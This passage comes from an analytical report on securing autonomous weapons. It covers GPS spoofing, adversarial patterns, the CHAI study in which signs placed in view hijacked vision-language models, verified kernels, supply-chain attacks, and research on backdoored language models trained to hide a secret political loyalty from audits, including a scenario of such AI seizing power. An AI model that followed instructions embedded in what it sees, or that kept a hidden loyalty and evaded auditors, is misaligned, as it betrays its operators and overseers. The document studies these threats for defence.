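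Galileo now authenticates its navigation data with a version of TESLA, the delayed-key method described earlier, so a receiver can reject forged data. But the receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, and an attacker can change those without invalidating the data by recording a genuine signal and rebroadcasting it a microsecond late. A stronger method authenticates the fast code that the receiver uses to time the signal. The attacker can't generate that code in advance and has to copy it as it arrives, which makes the delays harder to control.

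Military GPS encrypts the code, but each receiver then needs a secret key, which an enemy might recover from a captured weapon. Receivers also need to authenticate signals frequently. The civilian schemes that Shepard and colleagues reviewed in 2012 authenticated each signal only once every five minutes, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in that time.

Inertial sensors give a position that no radio signal can falsify. They measure acceleration and rotation, and the computer adds up the movements since launch, along with any small errors. If a sensor constantly misreads acceleration by 0.001 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by about 45 metres after five minutes and 180 metres after ten, because the error grows with the square of the time. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* puts the drift for weapons that lose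 satellite navigation at around 2,000 metres per 100 kilometres.

A drone can compare its satellite position with its own estimate and treat the satellite signal as suspect if the two disagree. This catches sudden jumps, but the check has to allow for drift in the drone's estimate. By the Kyiv Post's figure for that drift, an attacker who shifts the satellite position slowly enough could move the drone two kilometres off course over a 100-kilometre flight without setting off an alarm.

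The sensors also have to be fully independent. The Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS, but its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, and the false speed was enough to bring it down.

Other checks work because one transmitter can't easily imitate signals from many satellites. Real signals arrive from different directions, and a receiver with several antennas can detect when they all come from the same one. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) suggests that drones in a swarm can also compare positions. If they all receive the same false signals, they will calculate nearly the same position even though they are hundreds of metres apart. The survey also considers software trained to detect spoofing, but finds that too little realistic training data exists and that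 small drones have limited computing power.

Russia has been moving away from satellite navigation. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Geran drones can compare the ground below with stored images. An attacker can't change the landscape by radio, but a camera may see little at night or in cloud, and open water or fresh snow gives it few features to match. An autonomous weapon should therefore use all of these methods and not attack when they disagree about whether it is inside its target area.

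### Patterns that fool image recognition

The camera that protects a drone from false radio signals can also be deceived, for example by adversarial patterns. These are images or markings designed to make recognition software produce a wrong result, often without looking suspicious to a person.

Such patterns work because the software adds up many small pieces of evidence. Suppose it multiplies each of 100,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.001 or -0.001 and adds the results to get a score for "tank". If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.003. But someone who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then increases the score, which rises by 1, about 300 times as much. Real recognition models are more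 complicated, but they have the same kind of weakness.

To mislead a drone's vision software, an enemy has to paint or print a pattern on something the drone will see, because they can't edit the pixels inside the drone. The philosopher David Danks calls this "passive hacking" in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, because the attacker changes the weapon's surroundings rather than its computer. His example is a stop sign with tape on it, which many vehicles' software reads as a speed limit. Researchers have also misled lane-keeping software with dirt-like marks on a road.

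Physical patterns are less reliable than digital ones. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) note in *CHAI* that subtle changes often fail amid real-world noise, and that printed patches are limited by size and viewing angle. A drone approaching at speed sees an object from many distances and angles, so a pattern that fools it in one frame may fail in the next.

An army could hide its own tanks with a pattern that fools recognition software, which is a new form of camouflage. Making a bus look like a tank would be more worrying. A person can disguise a bus without any knowledge of AI, but a pattern might fool the software while the bus still looks normal to witnesses. A copy of the recognition model makes such a pattern much easier to design, which is one reason to encrypt the model. The code from the Zaporizhzhia wreckage would let Ukraine test patterns on the ground as often as it liked.

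Designers can train the model on known patterns, require the same result over many frames, and add a sensor such as a thermal camera, which paint may not fool. Danks thinks a complex system can always be tricked somehow, and that the realistic goal is to make it too much trouble for the enemy. Making it that difficult may be enough on an ordinary battlefield, where explosives are usually easier to use than a carefully tested pattern, but it is less reassuring if the same pattern works on every drone in a fleet.

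### When a sign in view acts as an order

Adversarial patterns make a drone misidentify an object. Written signs can also give it instructions if it uses a vision-language model, a type of AI that takes both images and text and answers in words. These models are attractive because a commander can describe a target or task in ordinary language, but they can also read, and may follow, text that someone else has placed in the scene.

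Burbano and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CHAI, for command hijacking against embodied AI. "Embodied" means that the model controls a machine. They used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B, on four tasks:

- **Emergency landing:** a drone has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
- **Driving:** a car has to wait while people cross the road. A sign tells it to do something else.
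- **Tracking:** a drone looks for a particular police car. The attacker puts lettering on a different car.
- **Robot car:** a real robotic vehicle has to stop behind another one. A printed sign on or beside the obstacle tells it to go ahead.

The attackers used another language model to generate short phrases, then searched for the phrase and colours that worked best across a set of images. They could query the target model and knew the instructions its designers had given it, but had no access to its internal workings. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attackers wanted, with the rate without an attack in brackets.

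| Task | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 72.8% (0%) | 66.4% (15.5%) |
| Driving | 81.8% (6.2%) | 54.7% (29.4%) |
| Tracking | 92.0% (0%) | 92.5% (14.5%) |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 87.8% (4.3%) | 54.3% (17.4%) |
| Robot car, sign beside it | 92.5% (4.3%) | 42.1% (17.4%) |

The bracketed figures matter for InternVL because it often made the dangerous choice even without a sign. In the driving task, the attack less than doubled its error rate. The signs also worked on images the attackers had not used to design them, succeeding 71% to 91% of the time against GPT-4o and 51% to 67% against InternVL. In a flight simulator, the attack sent a drone that had always picked the safe roof to the unsafe one in 92% of runs.

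In its explanations from the robot-car test, GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended it because the sign suggested it was safe. The researchers think GPT-4o was more vulnerable on unfamiliar images because it reads text better. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby might not understand a sign that the model follows.

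Both models date from 2024, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often current models would follow a sign's instructions. Better models might detect that an instruction makes no sense, but they also read signs from further away and in worse light. The attack doesn't work on simple recognition software, which doesn't interpret text as instructions. The Swedish drone scored its targets with a formula, so it would have processed a sign telling it to attack something else as another object in the image.

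### Misdirecting one weapon and commanding many

None of these attacks gives an outsider the lasting command that a coup would require. A sign works only while it is in a camera's view, and a spoofer works only while the weapon is in range and navigating by satellite. The controller's valid orders still get through unless someone is jamming the link. A stolen command key is much more useful because its holder can keep sending the same weapons new missions.

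Spoofing can affect many weapons at once, as in the Baltic, but it gives them all the same false position. To send each weapon to a different target, the attacker would have to track it and transmit separate signals to it without affecting its neighbours. A small group probably could not do this to thousands of weapons.

A small group might not need to command autonomous weapons to exploit them. If plotters already controlled some weapons, they could send false location signals to the rest, so that those weapons registered as outside their permitted area and held their fire. A rule meant to protect civilians from lost drones would then keep the weapons the plotters didn't control out of the fight. A single misdirected drone could also kill a president, and the attack might look like an accident.

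A false observation can have longer-lasting effects if the weapon stores it or passes it on. Scaleout's drones share their detection records, so one deceived drone might send others after the same wrong target. If a model keeps notes on what it has read, an instruction on a sign could affect the rest of its mission. An army can limit this by having each drone confirm a target with its own sensors before attacking, and by clearing the model's notes between missions.

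### Keeping authority out of the sensors

Designers should ensure that nothing a weapon senses can give it new permissions. Authenticated orders set out what it may do, and the sensors only help it choose among those actions. If an order permits attacks on armoured vehicles in area 7 until 15:00, a sign, a voice or a radio message without a valid signature can't add buses to the targets, extend the area or move the deadline.

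Sensor input can still withdraw a weapon's permission to fire. A weapon that detects a red cross or a white flag should hold its fire, even though neither carries a digital signature. An enemy can abuse this by painting red crosses on its tanks, which is a war crime and would make the weapon less effective, but would not make it attack anyone it would otherwise have spared.

Burbano and colleagues doubt that authentication can solve the problem for robots in general. A self-driving car has to follow directions from road workers it has never encountered, so it can't be limited to a list of trusted people. Weapons are an easier case because they have a known chain of command and don't need to take orders from strangers.

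Ordinary software can easily prevent sensor data from changing a weapon's instructions. One program checks signatures and stores the mission, while another analyses images and cannot change the stored mission. In a vision-language model, separate components convert the image and the written instructions into the same kind of numbers, which a single language model processes together. The language model has learned from examples which words to treat as instructions, and no fixed barrier stops it from treating words in the image the same way.

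Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in images, or filter out text before the images reach the model. Training makes the model less likely to follow instructions on a sign, but it could still do so. Filtering also removes useful text, including the markings that identify an ambulance.

Letting the model only make suggestions is safer. A separate program, with no access to the image, would compare each suggestion with the signed mission and block anything outside it. A sign with an instruction to attack a bus would fail even if the model followed it, provided that the program did not rely on the model to identify the object. If the model misidentified the bus as a tank, the program would need a second recognition system to catch the mistake. The program also couldn't correct a bad choice between permitted actions. If the mission allowed an emergency landing on either of two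 roofs, the program would not block a landing on the crowded one.

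## Limiting what an intruder can do inside the weapon's software

A program that checks a vision model's suggestions against the signed mission offers no protection if an intruder takes over the camera software and uses it to rewrite the checking program. Camera software is a likely target because it is large and constantly processes data that an enemy can influence. A careful designer therefore assumes that an intruder will take over the camera software and limits what they can do from there.

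### How one flaw can reach the whole weapon

Alhawi and colleagues point out that the software on many drones is monolithic. It runs as one large program with few internal barriers, so the code that reads the camera may share memory with the code that steers the drone.

Suppose the camera code reserves 1,000 bytes for a piece of data and copies in 1,200 without checking the length. The extra 200 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which might be the boundaries of the target area or the location of the next instruction to run. This bug is called a buffer overflow. An attacker who controls the extra bytes can sometimes make the computer run their own code with all the permissions of the original program, which may include steering the drone and firing the warhead.

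An intruder can also move from one computer to another. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a 2011 experiment in which researchers made a digital song that played normally but caused a buffer overflow in a car's CD player. The player shared a network with the car's other computers, and any computer on that network could replace the software on the rest, so the researchers could get from the CD player to the brakes. A drone whose camera, flight computer and warhead share one network could have the same weakness.

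### Partitions, permissions and a trusted core

Isolation separates the parts of the software from one another. The kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and hardware, divides the computer into partitions. If a program tries to write outside its own partition, the processor blocks the attempt. Partitions can exchange messages only through channels the designers have explicitly permitted, and permission to send doesn't include permission to receive.

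An autonomous weapon might have these partitions:

| Partition | What it may send | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Incoming messages, to the core | Keys, flight controls, warhead |
| Camera and recognition | Suggested targets, to the core | Keys, stored mission, warhead |
| Navigation and flight | Position reports, to the core | Keys, stored mission, warhead |
| Trusted core | Approved targets, to navigation; the arming signal, to the warhead | Nothing that it needs is off limits |

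An intruder in the camera partition can invent a tank at any position and suggest it as a target. The core rejects the suggestion if it breaks any limit in the signed mission. The intruder can still choose a victim inside the mission area or hide real targets, but can't enlarge the area, make the core accept a forged order or arm the warhead directly.

The core should be small because a bug anywhere in it could defeat the whole arrangement. It has to check signatures, store the mission, compare numbers and control the arming signal, but it doesn't have to recognise images or plan routes. Some of this code can be very short. Fisher and colleagues list a 407-line version of the HMAC authentication code, which other researchers have proved correct with 14,400 lines of proof.

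### What a proof covers

Testers can try only some of a program's possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and testing a billion of them a second would take about 585 years. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a statement about a program is true for every input. Engineers write a specification of precisely what the program must do and a model of how the program and the machine behave. They then write a proof that the program meets the specification, and software called a proof checker verifies each step.

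Suppose the specification for the core says that the arming switch is on only while the core holds a valid, unexpired order. The proof might go like this:

1. When the weapon starts, the switch is off, so the statement is true.
2. The "accept" operation stores an order only if its signature is valid and its deadline has not passed. If the statement was true before, it is still true afterwards.
3. The "arm" operation turns the switch on only if it finds a valid, unexpired order, so the statement stays true.
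4. The "expire" operation deletes an order at its deadline. If the switch was on, it is now on without an order, and the proof fails.
5. The engineers change "expire" so that it turns the switch off before the deadline passes. The statement now stays true after every operation.

Every sequence of operations begins at step 1, and each later operation keeps the statement true, so the proof covers sequences that nobody thought to test. A tester would have found this bug only by arming the weapon, waiting for the order to expire and then checking the switch.

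The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which an Australian research group, now called Data61, designed for this kind of separation. It consists of about 10,000 lines of C code, and its proof of correctness takes about 480,000 lines. As Fisher and colleagues explain, the group proved several properties:

- **Correctness:** the code does what its specification requires in every case, which rules out buffer overflows in the kernel.
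- **Integrity:** a program can't change data or gain permissions beyond what the kernel's access rules allow.
- **Separation:** with a suitable configuration, information can't pass between partitions except through permitted channels.
- **Compilation:** the machine code that runs on the processor matches the C code, so a faulty compiler can't undermine the proof.

These results depend on the hardware behaving as the model describes. Cameras and radios, for example, often write to memory without going through the processor. Designers must restrict where each device can write, or an intruder could use a device to get around the kernel.

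The configuration matters as much as the proof. If an engineer mistakenly gives the camera partition access to the arming signal, seL4 will enforce that permission, and the weapon will be insecure even though the proof is still correct.

A test of compilers shows how such assumptions fail in practice. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including a few in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, Regehr's team found no errors in CompCert's verified middle section of the kind it had found in every other compiler.

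Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five new vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formally verified code. Cryspen responded with a post about the strengths and limits of formal verification, and the two companies disagree about what the findings imply. A weapon would use this kind of library to check its orders, so the army would need to know exactly which parts the proof covers.

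### The HACMS tests

Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, tested these methods on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its two test aircraft were a small quadcopter with open-source software and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

An attacking team tried to break into the vehicles before the rebuild and again after each phase. It had six weeks for each assessment and access to the source code and design documents.

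| Stage | What the attackers had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rebuild | Source code and documents | They found serious flaws in every vehicle and took over the quadcopter in flight |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | The same | They could not break in by radio |
| Phase 2, both aircraft | The same, plus full control of the camera partition | They could not break in remotely, escape from the partition or disrupt the flight |
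| Phase 3 demonstration, Little Bird | Malicious software from a maintenance worker or inside a camera module | Neither could make the helicopter leave its permitted zone |

In the first assessment, the attackers connected to the flying quadcopter, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves. Fisher and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the manufacturer probably cared more about making sure that someone could always control the drone than about keeping strangers out.

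The engineers then rewrote much of the software in Ivory, a programming language that prevents memory errors such as buffer overflows. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid message that reached it would eventually affect the motors. The second proof rules out a drone that is secure only because it ignores every message. The new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and most of the original functions, including about 80% of the navigation between GPS waypoints.

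The second phase came closest to the case of an intruder in the camera computer. The engineers used seL4 to put the communications code in one partition and Linux, with an unverified vision program, in another. They gave the attackers root access to the Linux partition, which let them run any code there with full administrative rights. In one test the attackers struck from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the vision program, but the drone flew on normally. Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled with the new software.

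This also showed that engineers can protect an existing aircraft without rewriting all of its software. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher calls this a "cyber-retrofit" and compares it to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. DARPA says that parts of the US government and the defence and commercial industries have since adopted the tools.

### What the tests leave open

Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the attacking team's own report, is more cautious than the programme's best-known results. It says that the rebuilt systems had "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but that vulnerabilities remained at the end. The programme had also ruled some of the flaws in the original vehicles out of scope. During the programme, the attackers' assessments helped the engineers find and remove many more flaws.

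One of the problems the team found by hand was a replay attack on software written in Ivory. A language that prevents memory errors does not prevent replay attacks, so the specification has to include a rule against accepting old orders.

HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access, so it provides little evidence about the security of a drone that an enemy has captured and taken to a laboratory. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many systems at once. A coup would probably require an attack on that scale.

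The tests covered flight, communications and a camera program, but not weapon release, so applying the result to a warhead is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, since deciding whether an arming signal is permitted should take less code than flying a helicopter.

The attackers were human experts working before today's AI models existed. Their failure to break in over six weeks is less reassuring now that models can complete simulated network attacks that take experts many hours. A proof loses much less of its value, because it covers every input, whether a person or an AI produces it. But an AI may be better than a person at finding a wrong assumption behind the proof.

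### The falling cost of proof

For a long time, software went unverified mainly because verification was expensive. The team behind seL4 spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel and 20 verifying it, of which 11 went to the proof and nine to improving the team's tools. Few people could do the work. A 2006 estimate put the number of formal methods experts worldwide at under 5,000.

AI has since taken over much of that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says that the project took a few weeks.

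Claude started from 239 existing tests that feed random data to a library and check for crashes. It turned them into proofs that each compiled test program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the model also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed.

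These results are narrower than the proof of seL4. They apply to single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. They cover only the functions that the tests exercise, and they mostly rule out crashes rather than wrong answers, so a signature library that accepted a forged order without crashing could pass.

The verification of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, is a closer comparison with seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describe it in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used AI agents, and the project took 102 days, including building the verification framework. That would be a little over half a person-year if both researchers had worked on nothing else.

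The proof shows that no user program, however malicious, can corrupt the kernel's memory. It does not yet show that programs can't leak data to each other, where seL4's proofs are stronger, or that the system keeps making progress. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model, which the proof has to assume is correct.

The AI-written proof has about 240 lines for every line of kernel code, compared with 48 for seL4's human-written proof. The extra length matters little because nobody has to read the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that an AI's mistakes do no harm here, since the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely.

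People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but notes that verified systems can still have bugs. In a weapon, a specification that didn't cover expired orders would let through the arming bug described above, however much AI effort went into the proof.

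Weapon makers also need a model of the processor they use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) reports a proof covering a complete program on x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers. The Jetson modules in the Russian and Swedish drones use a third type, ARM. A designer could verify the core for ARM, or put it on a separate RISC-V chip and leave the image recognition on the Jetson.

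### Whether the complex part can get around the core

HACMS offers an answer to Klincewicz's argument that a weapon complex enough to act lawfully must be open to hijacking. The attackers controlled all of the complex Linux partition but could not disturb the flight. One lesson Fisher and colleagues draw is "Don't verify all code". The code that checks orders and releases the weapon needs to be proved correct, but the rest can have bugs as long as it cannot bypass that code.

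Stopping the rest of the software from bypassing the core requires both a good kernel and an arming signal that comes only from the core, with no second wire from the flight computer. The core also needs trustworthy information. If it gets the drone's position from the navigation partition, an intruder there can report that the drone is over area 7 when it is over a barracks. The core could have its own inertial sensor and satellite receiver, although an attacker might still spoof the receiver.

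Small attack drones pose another difficulty because they fly into the target and explode rather than releasing a bomb. Once the warhead is armed, whoever controls the steering chooses what it hits. The core therefore has to disarm the warhead whenever the drone leaves the target area, or override the steering as the HACMS boundary software did. A disarmed drone can still hurt someone by falling on them, but it does much less harm than one that explodes.

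The core must also remain the program that the engineers verified, so the weapon should accept only signed updates to it. None of these measures stops an insider who has a valid key.

It is unclear whether armies will pay for this in cheap drones. The makers of the Zaporizhzhia drones did not even encrypt the computer module. A small extra processor would probably add little to the price of a drone that already carries a Jetson module, and a manufacturer could use the same verified core in every model. The engineering work may be harder to justify when an army needs the weapon next month.

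### Wrong choices within the rules

Even a perfect core can't guarantee that the weapon attacks the right object. The core can check the target area and the deadline because both are numbers, but nobody knows how to define an armoured vehicle precisely in terms of pixels. To identify one, the core has to rely on a neural network, which may mistake a bus for a tank even if no intruder has interfered.

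*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) identifies the lack of clear requirements as a major obstacle to verifying autonomous systems. It also warns that systems that learn can become excessively complex, and that any assurance holds only in the conditions it was designed for. Researchers can prove, for example, that small changes to the pixels of a particular image won't change the label a neural network gives it, but that doesn't prove the label is right.

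A second recognition system can catch some of the first one's mistakes. If each system mistakes one bus in 100 for an armoured vehicle and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one bus in 10,000. But two networks trained on similar pictures will often fail on the same buses, so both could be wrong about close to one bus in 100.

Tighter permissions reduce the harm from the mistakes that remain. The core can enforce a small area, a short deadline and a limit on the number of attacks, whatever the network outputs. A network that mistakes buses for tanks is much less dangerous in an empty desert than in a city, so commanders need to choose the area with the network's weaknesses in mind.

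These limits also reduce what plotters could do by corrupting the recognition software on many weapons. The plotters could kill people where the controller had already authorised an attack, but they could not send the weapons to the capital. Weapons that guard the capital with standing permission to fire at ground targets are an exception, because the government is already inside their permitted area.

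## Hidden access through suppliers, updates and trained models

The company that makes a weapon can tamper with it without breaking in, because its engineers write the code that checks orders, sign the updates that replace that code, and train the model that recognises targets. A programmer there can add a flaw instead of having to find one, as an outsider would, and can see whether the company's own tests catch it. The army then receives the change as part of a product it bought. This potentially makes the maker the most capable intruder. The person responsible could be the company's chief executive, a single employee, or a foreign spy who has got into its computers.

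### How a weapon checks its own software

Every time a weapon starts, secure boot checks that nobody has replaced its software, including the verified core. It relies on a fingerprint, a short number computed from data. If anyone alters the data, the fingerprint changes.

1. At the factory, the maker permanently records the fingerprint of its public key in the processor.
2. When someone switches the weapon on, the processor runs a tiny program that is built into the chip and that nobody can change.
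3. This program confirms that the stored public key matches the fingerprint. It then uses the key to check the maker's signature on the next program, the bootloader.
4. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the other programs and the recognition model.
5. If a check fails, the weapon refuses to run that program and stays unarmed.

A thief who swaps the memory card therefore gets a weapon that won't start. The army still needs a way to repair the software, so the weapon accepts signed updates:

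1. The maker's engineers turn the new source code into a program that the processor can run, which is called a build. They sign it with the maker's private key.
2. The weapon receives the update by cable or radio and stores it next to the old version without running it.
3. The weapon checks the signature and the version number, and rejects anything older than a stored minimum. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old version, which the maker really did sign, and use a flaw that the maker has since repaired.
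4. The weapon restarts with the new version, and goes back to the old one if the new one doesn't work.
5. If the new version works, the weapon raises the minimum.

### One key for every weapon

None of these steps checks what an update does. Suppose a weapon accepts a new target area only if three officers have signed it. An update can reduce the requirement to one signature, or replace the officers' keys with someone else's. Whoever holds the key for signing updates therefore has more power over the weapon than any commander. If 10,000 weapons use the same public key to verify updates, a single signed update can change all of them.

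An intruder who can alter software before it is signed may not need to steal the signing key. By September 2019, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence had got into the computers of the American software company SolarWinds. They added malicious code to its network-management program while the company was building it. SolarWinds signed the altered program and sent it out in 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed it, including several US government agencies. An intruder could reach a whole swarm of drones in the same way through a channel like Scaleout's, which can send new recognition models to every drone in the swarm.

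### Making a malicious update harder to hide

A weapon can require every update to carry two signatures, one from the maker and one from the army, or a threshold signature that both must help produce. Either method stops a thief who has only one party's key. It adds little protection against the maker if the army signs updates without checking them.

To check a program using reproducible builds, the army builds it from the source code on its own computers and compares the result with the maker's version. If the two match bit for bit, nobody added anything during the build. Such a comparison would have exposed the malicious SolarWinds code. Builds usually don't match at first, because the tools insert details such as the date, and engineers have to remove these differences. The maker also has to hand over its source code, and the method can't reveal a backdoor that is already in that code,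 which takes careful reading or a proof to find.

The maker might also send a special update to only a few weapons, such as those that guard the parliament. An update log makes this hard to hide. Its operator publishes the fingerprint of every update in a list that it can add to but can't otherwise change unnoticed. The operator combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number represents the whole list. If the log has a million entries, the maker can prove that an update is among them by sending about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. The weapon installs only updates that come with such a proof.

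A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the code, so even a secretive army could publish its log. The log doesn't block a bad update, but the legislature's inspectors could ask to see the code behind any entry they don't recognise. A dishonest operator could show the weapons one list and the inspectors another. To prevent this, the weapon can require the inspectors' signature on the number that stands for the list.

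Weapons should also reject updates during a mission. The core could accept an update only while the weapon is unarmed and connected to a cable, and only once several days have passed since the log entry appeared. Plotters then could not reprogram weapons in flight, and the inspectors would have time to object. The wait could also leave weapons open to attack, because AI models can already turn a published repair into an attack before users have installed it. An army could allow urgent repairs sooner if more people sign them, but plotters would claim that their own update was urgent.

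### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

These defences work less well for trained models. A model is a file of millions or billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what it will do in every situation. The file is also difficult to reproduce. Training involves a huge number of additions, the computer rounds each result, and the order of the additions can vary between runs, so two runs on the same data often produce different files. Even an exact copy would not help if someone had tampered with the training data, because the copy would contain the same backdoor.

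A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger. Suppose a drone's recognition model adds up the evidence in an image and reports an armoured vehicle if the total is above zero. A typical tank scores 5. An attacker adds pictures of tanks with a particular marking to the training data and labels them "bus", and the model learns to subtract 20 whenever it detects the marking. A typical tank with the marking now scores −15, so the drone ignores it. Tests on ordinary pictures don't reveal the backdoor, because those pictures don't contain the marking.

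Trying possible triggers is an impractical way to find a backdoor. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10<sup>16</sup> possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about 317 years. *AI Integrity* (2026) contrasts such subversion with sabotage, which makes a model less capable and is relatively easy to detect by measuring its performance.

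Someone who doesn't work for a model's maker can still plant a backdoor in it. Influencing some of the training data may be enough, and much of that data can come from outside. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

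### Planting a loyalty and looking for it

Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight Chinese language model, to favour one politician under conditions more complicated than a fixed trigger. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved as a normal assistant. The training data also included conversations that were about other politicians or lacked the extreme views, and in these the model refused. This trained it to keep the loyalty hidden in similar situations.

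The researchers then questioned each model with five techniques, such as asking directly about its loyalties or writing the beginning of its answer for it. The last column gives the result for the most successful technique.

| Model | Poisoned share of the training data | Loyal behaviour when the conditions were met | Detection, politician unknown | Detection, politician known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
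| 1.5 billion parameters | About 65% | 70.0% | 0% | 10% |
| 7 billion | About 65% | 69.5% | 0% | 17% |
| 32 billion | About 65% | 70.0% | 0% | 13% |
| 7 billion | 12.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 billion | 6.25% | 64.5% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 billion | 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the testers which views activated the loyalty did not help when they didn't know which politician the model was loyal to. Each detection rate comes from only 30 answers, so the differences between the models mean little. But the overall result suggests that an army that can only question a model from outside would struggle to detect such a loyalty.

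The researchers reduced the poisoned share by adding harmless data, while keeping the model's exposure to poisoned examples roughly constant at about 48,000. The lower rows therefore don't show that a few examples are enough. A simple backdoor, in which a fixed sentence triggered a fixed reply, needed fewer than 900 examples to work every time. At first it also misfired on up to 21% of other inputs, which might alert a tester, but more training reduced this to 1%.

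Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers gave another AI model 100 random samples from each dataset and asked it to rate how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the dataset was poisoned, seven samples received the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 3.125%, three samples received it and one was poisoned, but a single such find would be enough to start an investigation.

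Finding the poisoned documents would be much harder if the attacker had used only 250. In each of the three diluted datasets, the model gave its highest rating to two of the harmless samples, or about 2%. At that rate, a search through 100 million documents would produce about two million false alarms and find at most 250 poisoned documents. Lamerton and Roger also cite work suggesting that attackers can write poisoned data that evades such monitoring altogether.

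Examining a model's internals may be a more promising way to find backdoors than questioning it. In earlier experiments, simple measurements of a model's internal activity detected some backdoors, and other internal methods recovered hidden goals that direct questioning never revealed. It is unclear how well these methods work against an attacker who trains the model to defeat them. An army that buys a model should still insist on receiving the training data and the model's parameters, because without them it can only test the model by questioning it.

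The experiment used chat models, so its results may not apply directly to weapons. The recognition software in a small drone only labels objects, so a backdoor could make it miss a marked tank but could not make it loyal to a politician. The trusted core would also still confine the weapon to its signed mission. A more general model that plans operations could do more damage and would probably have more ways to hide it.

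### AI that is secretly loyal to its developer

Forethought describes how such a loyalty might lead to a coup. The chief executive of an AI company replaces most of the staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, which eventually design the AI for military robots. The robots pass the army's security tests and later seize power. No other person has to know about the loyalty in this scenario, so no colleague is in a position to refuse or warn someone.

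Forethought concedes that this depends on AI far more capable than in 2025, when it published the argument, and on armies replacing people with that AI. It also expects careful testing before military use, and pressure to make such systems obey the law. But it argues that a company with a large technical lead over its inspectors could probably hide a loyalty from their tests. In its passage on politically biased models, *AI Integrity* similarly calls such attacks unlikely at current levels of capability, partly because AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development.

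Lamerton and Roger's results support the claim that a loyalty is hard to detect, but they don't show that it would be useful in a coup. Their models encouraged a user to act and did not carry out a plan, and nobody tested whether they would pass the loyalty on to a successor. The loyalty was also unreliable in unfamiliar situations. In 300 automated audits of the three diluted models, loyal behaviour appeared only three times. Behaviour this rare is harder to find, but it is also less useful to a plotter, who needs thousands of robots to respond to a signal that nobody can safely rehearse. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable.

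Forethought mainly recommends that independent auditors examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. It also wants companies to secure their training systems against their own senior executives, and to build research AI that refuses to insert a hidden loyalty. The last two measures would have to be in place before an executive replaces the staff who could enforce them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

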